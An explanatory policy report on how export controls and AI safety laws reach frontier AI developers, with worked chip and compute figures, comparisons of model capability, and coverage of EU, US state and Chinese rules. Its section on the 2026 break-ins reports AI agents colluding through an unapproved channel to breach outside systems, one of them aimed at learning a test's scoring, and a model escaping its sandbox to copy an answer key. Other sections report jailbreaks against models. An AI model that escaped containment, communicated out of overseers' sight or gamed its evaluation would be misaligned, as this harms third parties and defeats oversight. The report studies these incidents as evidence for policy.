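# Jurisdictional Coverage Gaps in Export Controls and Licensing for Frontier AI

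## What decides whom an AI export control or licence binds?

Governments restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their development, mainly through export controls and AI safety laws. Whether one of these laws binds a developer, supplier or customer depends on where the company has its headquarters, where its chips are, whose technology it uses and where it sells. A coverage gap is development or access that a law aims to govern but that falls outside its legal scope. The United States has the most extensive controls, which mainly target China and which it coordinates with allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

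### Permission to ship, permission to build, duty to tell

An export control requires government permission before specified goods, software or technology go to specified places, people or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* lists a shipment or transmission out of the country as the first kind of export. The control therefore applies to an item and its movement. A company that buys chips in Texas and trains a model on them there exports nothing by doing so, and it needs no export licence for the work, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

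Licensing of AI development would attach to the model, and a developer would need permission before training it, using it internally or releasing it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a tool of regulation, describes one version, a licence to use large amounts of AI computing power. Critics of the idea fear it would reduce competition, centralise power and lead to regulatory capture, in which the licensed firms steer the regulator.

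A duty to disclose is weaker than a requirement to get either kind of permission. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and to share their safety test results. This duty did not let officials refuse a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

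### Five facts that give a state its reach

International law limits how far these rules can reach. According to *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, a state may make law for conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with what it wants to regulate. The primer lists six traditional grounds: territory, effects, nationality, harm to the state's own nationals, protection of the state itself, and universal jurisdiction. A state can have the power to make a law without the power to enforce it.

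In practice, whom an AI regulation binds depends mostly on five facts. These can place different parts of one business under different governments. A hypothetical laboratory, for example, has its headquarters in Beijing and a subsidiary in Singapore. It rents US-designed chips in a data centre in Thailand, employs researchers in London and sells access to its model to customers in Paris.

| Fact | Part of the laboratory | Government with a claim |
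|---|---|---|
| Activity on the state's territory | Head office, subsidiary, data centre, London staff | China, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom, each on its own soil |
| Nationality or headquarters | The parent company; the subsidiary | China for the parent; Singapore for the company registered there |
| Origin of the item or technology | The chips in Thailand | United States |
| Sale into the state's market | The model that the Paris customers use | France and the European Union |
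| Release of technology to foreign nationals | Controlled know-how that reaches the London staff | United States or China, depending on whose technology it is |

Territory is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. Thailand can inspect or close the data centre, and Britain can regulate what happens in the London office. But a Thai order has no force outside Thailand, and the laboratory can rent a data centre elsewhere. The United States has no territorial claim, because nothing in the example happens on American soil.

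China uses nationality to extend the reach of its export controls. Its export control law covers exports from China and also transfers of controlled items by Chinese people and companies to non-Chinese nationals, as the trade-software firm AEB explains in *Extraterritorial applications in export controls*. The United States cannot treat a Beijing company as its own national, but it uses the location of headquarters to identify customers who may not have its chips without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the controls already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, had its headquarters in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes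 China. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, even though Singapore regards it as a local company.

The American rule bases its jurisdiction on the origin of the chips. US controls still apply to an item after its first sale, when it is sent from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or transferred within a country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover goods that a factory abroad makes with US technology, such as a chip designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan. Whoever ships or holds the chips must get the licence. In the example, these are the chip seller and the Thai operator, and the US government reaches the laboratory only through them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November 2026 advanced chips have needed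 a licence to go to Thailand or Singapore, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US and the supplier reports the transaction. They also need a licence to go to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

American officials control the next shipment of chips, but they have no power to enter the Thai building and switch the servers off. An operator that was already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". That threat is more serious for a business that must keep buying new chips than for one that already has all the hardware it wants.

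Whether origin alone makes a "genuine connection" is debatable, since it is not among the six traditional grounds for jurisdiction. The closest are effects and the protective principle, which concerns threats to a state's own security. Voetelink (2022) examines the limits that international law places on applying export controls to foreigners who operate wholly abroad, and describes the United States as the most active state in doing so.

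Some rules bind a developer because it sells into a market. The EU's AI Act applies to a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the developer is based, so the Paris contracts bring the laboratory under European rules. The laboratory could avoid those rules by giving up its European customers, and it could continue training in Thailand. It cannot avoid the American chip rules as easily while the best chips are designed in the US.

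### The deemed export

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, even if nothing is shipped. This is called a "deemed export". SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a research laboratory in California, gives examples of a release, such as letting someone read specifications or plans, talking the technology through, or providing hands-on training. The Bureau of Industry and Security determines the person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs.

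The London researchers are outside the United States, so the concept applies to them in a modified form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.2* (2014) classed a release of technology to a foreign national outside the United States as a reexport if the technology was subject to the EAR. This is an older text of the EAR, and BIS has since renumbered its provisions. If a Chinese citizen on the London staff receives a US chip designer's controlled drawings, the law can treat the drawings as having gone to China.

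Running a training program on a rented US chip does not fall under this basis, because it does not reveal how to design or make the chip. Methods that the London team invents without controlled US technology do not become US technology just because the code ran on a US chip. Chinese law can likewise require permission if the Beijing head office gives a British researcher technology that is on China's own control list.

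### Why governments regulate chips

Chips are the input to the laboratory's model that Washington can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons: large computing facilities are detectable, suppliers can exclude buyers, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties because anyone with a copy can make another. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, reports that chips from US companies made up 96 per cent of the AI computing capacity counted by Stanford University's AI Index in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for 67 per cent of the total, Google's for 18 per cent and Amazon's for 11 per cent.

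BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The official formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives.

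Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, serves as an example. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for users of its computing cluster, gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the BIS formula does not count the shortcut. Without it the rate is half, 1,979 trillion. This already includes the factor of 2, so MacTOPS is 989.5:

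2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Calculating at 16 bits gives the same answer, because the chip works at half the speed on numbers twice as long. The main control on data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance per unit area of silicon.

The November 2026 rule on remote access (using chips over a network without possessing them) sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the combined TPP of multiple chips. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s exceed that threshold. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a consistent figure of about 750 chips, citing TechCrunch. If the invented laboratory rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand, it uses about 31.7 million aggregate TPP, well over the threshold.

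The same chip data show why large training runs are hard to hide. At its theoretical peak speed on 16-bit numbers, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 758 would need a little over four years, and a cluster of 20,000 would need about two months. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the peak.

TPP does not measure what a model can do. Even training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two ways a fixed threshold can fail: better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and enhancements made after training, which take little compute, may add abilities that the threshold does not account for.

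### Gap, weak enforcement or permission

When a Chinese developer can use advanced US chips, the reason is sometimes a gap in the law. For years lawyers saw rented chips as such a gap. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, likewise wrote that BIS had not broadly regulated remote access alone, although 2025 guidance warned that some military and weapons-related uses could require a licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS express power over remote access. On this reading, the laboratory could lawfully rent its chips in Thailand before November 2026, and only a new rule could stop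 it.

If the Thai operator instead flies the servers to Beijing with false papers, it breaks an existing rule, and the failure is one of enforcement. The American Action Forum concludes that chips still reach banned destinations mainly because officials cannot track them at scale. More inspectors or better tracking might help, but a broader prohibition would add little.

In a third case, the government has the power to refuse a licence but grants it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200, a newer relative of the H100. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million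 H200s. If the laboratory gets a licence and installs H200s in Beijing, the control has applied to it in full, and any objection to the outcome is an objection to the policy. Enforcement can still fail afterwards, because the licences limit resale and remote use by third parties, and Tang and Tran doubt that officials can verify compliance with those limits inside China.

It is now disputed whether the chip rentals were violations or a coverage gap. BIS says they have required a licence since October 2023, when it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this as a prohibition that nobody could see at the time, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, it failed to pursue violations for which the Thai operator may be liable. But BIS's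 earlier advice suggests that the rentals were a coverage gap, and so does its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute.

### Leakage

A rule can also push activity out of its own reach. Leakage is the increase a rule causes in an activity outside its reach, divided by the decrease it causes inside. If a rule removes 100 units of an activity inside its reach and adds 30 outside, leakage is 30 per cent and the activity falls by 70 units overall. If leakage is above 100 per cent, the rule increases the total amount of the activity it was meant to reduce.

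Suppose the laboratory loses 1,000 chips' worth of computing in Thailand and replaces 300 chips' worth with Chinese-made chips at home. Leakage is 30 per cent if the rule caused all of that replacement, but 10 per cent if the laboratory had planned to install 200 of the 300 chips anyway. The same difficulty arises in measuring actual leakage, because growth in China's chipmaking counts only to the extent that the controls caused it. Some observers believe that US controls sped up China's drive to make its own chips, while others reply that the drive was under way before the first major controls of October 2022.

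Some leakage may also be illegal. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on cloud rental could send some firms back to buying hardware, which could increase grey-market trade and smuggling. The ratio also counts units of computing regardless of how they are used, so 30 units that move to a place with no safety rules might carry more risk than the 70 that disappeared.

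## Where is the highest-risk AI development, and how much of it is outside allied states?

"Highest-risk" can mean the most capable models. The model best at finding and exploiting software flaws can do the most damage, whether a criminal uses it or it acts against its developer's intentions. It can also mean the models with the weakest safeguards at a given level of capability. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs, and banning users who misuse the model.

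In 2026 the most capable models come from the United States, while most of the evidence of weak safeguards near the frontier concerns Chinese models. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and run them without the developer's supervision.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6. Both figures are uncertain by several points. OpenAI's newer model scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

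Epoch estimated in May that leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by four months on average since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is a rough guide to China's position, although Epoch grouped models by openness rather than by country.

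The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, arrived at a longer lag. In May it put V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrows a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together:

probability that a model solves a task = σ(θ − δ)

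Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, from cyber security to mathematics, and compares the scores with the models' release dates. V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

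The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only cyber skills. It matches each open-weight model with a closed model of similar performance and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was behind the frontier even when it was released.

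AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results and says they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed American models made in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the newer findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* extend the comparison.

| Source | Comparison | Ability tested | Lag |
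|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | General score | About 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
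| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 74 per cent for V4 Pro and 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can leak into training data, so the private result is probably the better guide.

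It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May. The US think tank CFR said in its comment on V4 that the American lead might be widening. All these figures measure the lag from public release, so they exclude models that laboratories use internally before offering them to anyone.

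### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest American models, in tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps), and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own benchmarks, however, generally placed K3 below Fable 5, though above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

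K3 was much weaker at offensive cyber work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build attacks on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, as The Decoder reported. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

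The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes call their results preliminary.

Newer models have since overtaken K3 on the Intelligence Index, a general score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Figures from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026), give K3 a score of 44 and Xiaomi's own new open-weight model 46.3. The American model Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

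### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that the United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI development. The distribution of computing power explains part of this lead. China's share of that computing power depends on whether one counts by location, owner or user.

Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15 per cent, though these figures may be out of date because the stock grows so quickly. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The ownership dataset tracks chips from five large suppliers and does not capture every owner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses this dataset to estimate China's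 share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power.

Counting by user gives a higher figure. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A colleague estimated demand instead and got 2.8 million, though he concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Stanford HAI (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so Chinese users have about 16 per cent of it if the counts are comparable.

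Much of that computing relies on American technology. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, forecasts that remote access will supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, Business Standard reports. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites the same think tank's estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing this year as the United States.

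A country's share of chips is also a poor measure of its share of frontier development. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A Chinese developer with a small share of the total can therefore train a strong model if it concentrates what it has.

### Safeguards at Chinese and Western developers

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

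The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a starker result from SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. This result is compatible with the earlier one if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly criminal wording. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work either.

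Safeguards on Western models fail too. The Next Web also reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness or cut off a user, but once weights are public, anyone who runs them can remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

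Part of the difference between the countries therefore comes from open versus closed release. OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and users can remove the safeguards from those in the same way, but the American open-weight models in Epoch's May data were well behind the frontier. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it did not test any extra protection that Z.ai applies to its hosted service.

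American and Chinese developers differ more clearly in the safety work they publish. Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web, published no safety framework for it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author favours action to weaken China's AI developers, argues that American developers publish extensive documentation and Chinese developers do not. The article also concedes that Chinese models have received less outside scrutiny; K3 was the first to receive a standalone assessment from AISI. A company that publishes little may still test extensively, but outsiders must then depend on a few government and nonprofit tests, which can stop. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda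 and censorship in Chinese models.

### The 2026 break-ins

Refusal tests measure what a model does for a user with bad intentions, but the most serious known incidents of 2026 began inside American laboratories and involved no such user.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of cyber skills. The evaluation organisation METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

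Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the Chinese model K3 left a security firm's test environment, reached the open internet and copied the answer key from a public website without breaking into anyone's system.

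The more capable American models did more damage than K3, even though K3's low refusal rates would have suggested it was the greater danger. This fits the first meaning of "highest-risk", because capability determines how far an agent gets once containment fails. The difference in damage is weak evidence that Chinese laboratories contain their agents better, because outsiders learned of the American cases largely from the victim and the developers, and Chinese developers disclose less. The incidents took place at companies that allied governments can regulate directly, though not through export controls, which do not cover a company's domestic tests of its own models.

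Open weights had a protective use as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence during the July attack.

### Would a rule on allied developers hand over the lead?

Critics argue that if the United States and its allies required their developers to slow down and China did not, Chinese developers would soon overtake them, and equally capable models would be built by developers with worse safeguards. This argument holds only if Chinese developers are close behind, progress abroad continues when the leader slows, and whoever takes the lead has worse safeguards.

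A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first two premises. Let each side's pace be the months of progress it makes per calendar month, where 1 is the pace before the rule:

months until the follower catches up = lag ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

With a lag of six months, an unaffected follower would catch up in six months if allied developers halted completely, in a year if a rule halved the leader's pace, and in ten years if a testing requirement slowed the leader by 5 per cent. So the argument is strong against a long pause but weak against a modest safety duty, even with the short lags that Epoch and AISI measured. The lag is also longer in some dangerous skills, as K3's failure at the hardest attacks showed.

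The most doubtful premise is that followers progress independently of the leader, since they use its chips, its research and its models' outputs. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot used advanced chips directly and through clusters in Thailand, and trained K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. These are accusations from a government with a stake in the matter, though thezvi also judged K3 "somewhat distilled", meaning trained partly on another model's outputs. The use of research is harder to trace because ideas spread through papers and staff who change employers.

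The three kinds of dependence would respond differently to a slowdown. If American laboratories released fewer new models and papers, followers would have fewer outputs and ideas to copy and would slow down too. In the example where the leader's pace halves, a follower that slowed to three-quarters of its former pace would need two years to catch up instead of one, and a follower that slowed to half would never catch up. A rule that slowed only American laboratories would not change Chinese access to American chips, which only tighter chip controls would reduce.

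Chinese developers have also made progress of their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data, and argues that controls on chips alone will not stop Chinese progress. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips, with a target date of 2027, according to Business Standard. If that succeeds, DeepSeek will depend less on foreign chips, though Huawei's currently small output suggests that the shift will be slow. Chatham House also expects circumvention to concentrate in the gaps between national rules, which is a reason for allies to act together even if this does not bind China.

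The premise about safeguards holds for the models that laboratories have tested so far, at least for misuse by the public. It is harder to know whether it would hold for a Chinese developer in the lead, because none has yet had the world's most capable model. Scientific American explains that giving away K3's weights helps Moonshot spread its model beyond its own limited computing and compete with stronger closed rivals. A company in the lead would have less need to do this. China also might not do everything it could to take the lead. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about a single race to the most powerful system. He attributed this partly to policy and partly to a shortage of computing and capital, so these priorities could change if the shortage ends.

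## Which developers do AI safety and licensing laws reach?

None of the main allied jurisdictions requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model, so the long allied slowdown that critics fear would need new legislation. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents. The United Kingdom still had no comprehensive AI law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties and small fines.

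### The EU AI Act

The Act binds foreign developers through Article 2, which covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity. Supplying a model for free or over the internet can count.

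All such providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how the model works. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception.

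A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, and a token is a short piece of text. The 6 stands for about two operations per weight to run the model forwards and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its leading model of December 2024:

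6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3 competed with strong American models of its day, but its training compute was only a third of the EU threshold and about 3 per cent of the 10^26 operations in the American laws. Newer Chinese models may well have used more. Still, V3 shows that efficient training can keep a capable model below a fixed threshold, a weakness the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also points out. As a partial remedy, the EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

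A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering its model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has someone in the EU to question, but fines for breaking the model rules fall on the provider.

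The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider for refusing. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

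These powers are only a few months old. The hardest case for the Commission would be a developer with no European staff or assets, since it could ignore a fine and the Commission would have little to seize. Many developers have accepted the rules in advance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a detailed way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025 and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that did not sign.

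### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage (The New Republic, *Risk Assessment*).

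California's SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies. But a California court can hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state, and a laboratory in Hangzhou with no office, customers or contracts in California may have none. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company just above the law's revenue threshold.

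The revenue test also leaves out some companies inside the state. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with an office in Palo Alto, said when it was founded in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a company can spend billions of investors' dollars on training and still have no revenue. If it crosses the computing threshold, it must report critical incidents but does not have to publish a framework.

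New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to restricting release, since it would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

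The Carnegie Endowment traces this preference for disclosure partly to the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that relied more on legal liability and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. CSIS also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

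### China's approval of public services

China comes closer than any allied state to requiring permission for a release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a developer submits its model to the regulator's provincial office, which tests it and sends the file to Beijing. The developer waits for acceptance before launching. A company building an app on a model that has already passed can use a shorter procedure called registration. The regulator had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025.

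A technical standard that China published in 2024 shows what this assessment measured. Assessors drew at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. Approval is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will help a user build a working cyberattack step by step, which is where CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards weakest.

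The measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model for internal use, or sell access only to foreigners, without this approval. Foreign companies that serve the mainland public must comply, and the regulator can have their services blocked if they do not.

| Law | What triggers it | Foreign developers | Models used only internally | Open-weight models | Main sanction |
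|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Covered if they offer a model there; must appoint a representative | Mostly outside | Covered, with lighter duties unless the model has systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | No exemption, but courts need a link to the state | Large developers must assess the risks and report to the state | Covered | $1 million per violation |
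| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large developers' frameworks must address the risks | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the mainland public | Covered if they serve that public; the regulator can block them | Outside | Hosted services covered; publishing weights alone apparently is not | Suspension of the service |

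### Models that stay inside the company

Rules that apply when a model is released have the least effect on work inside a laboratory, such as the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer can therefore stay outside the Act by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but one that plans a European launch may have to notify the Commission and begin its risk assessment before the launch.

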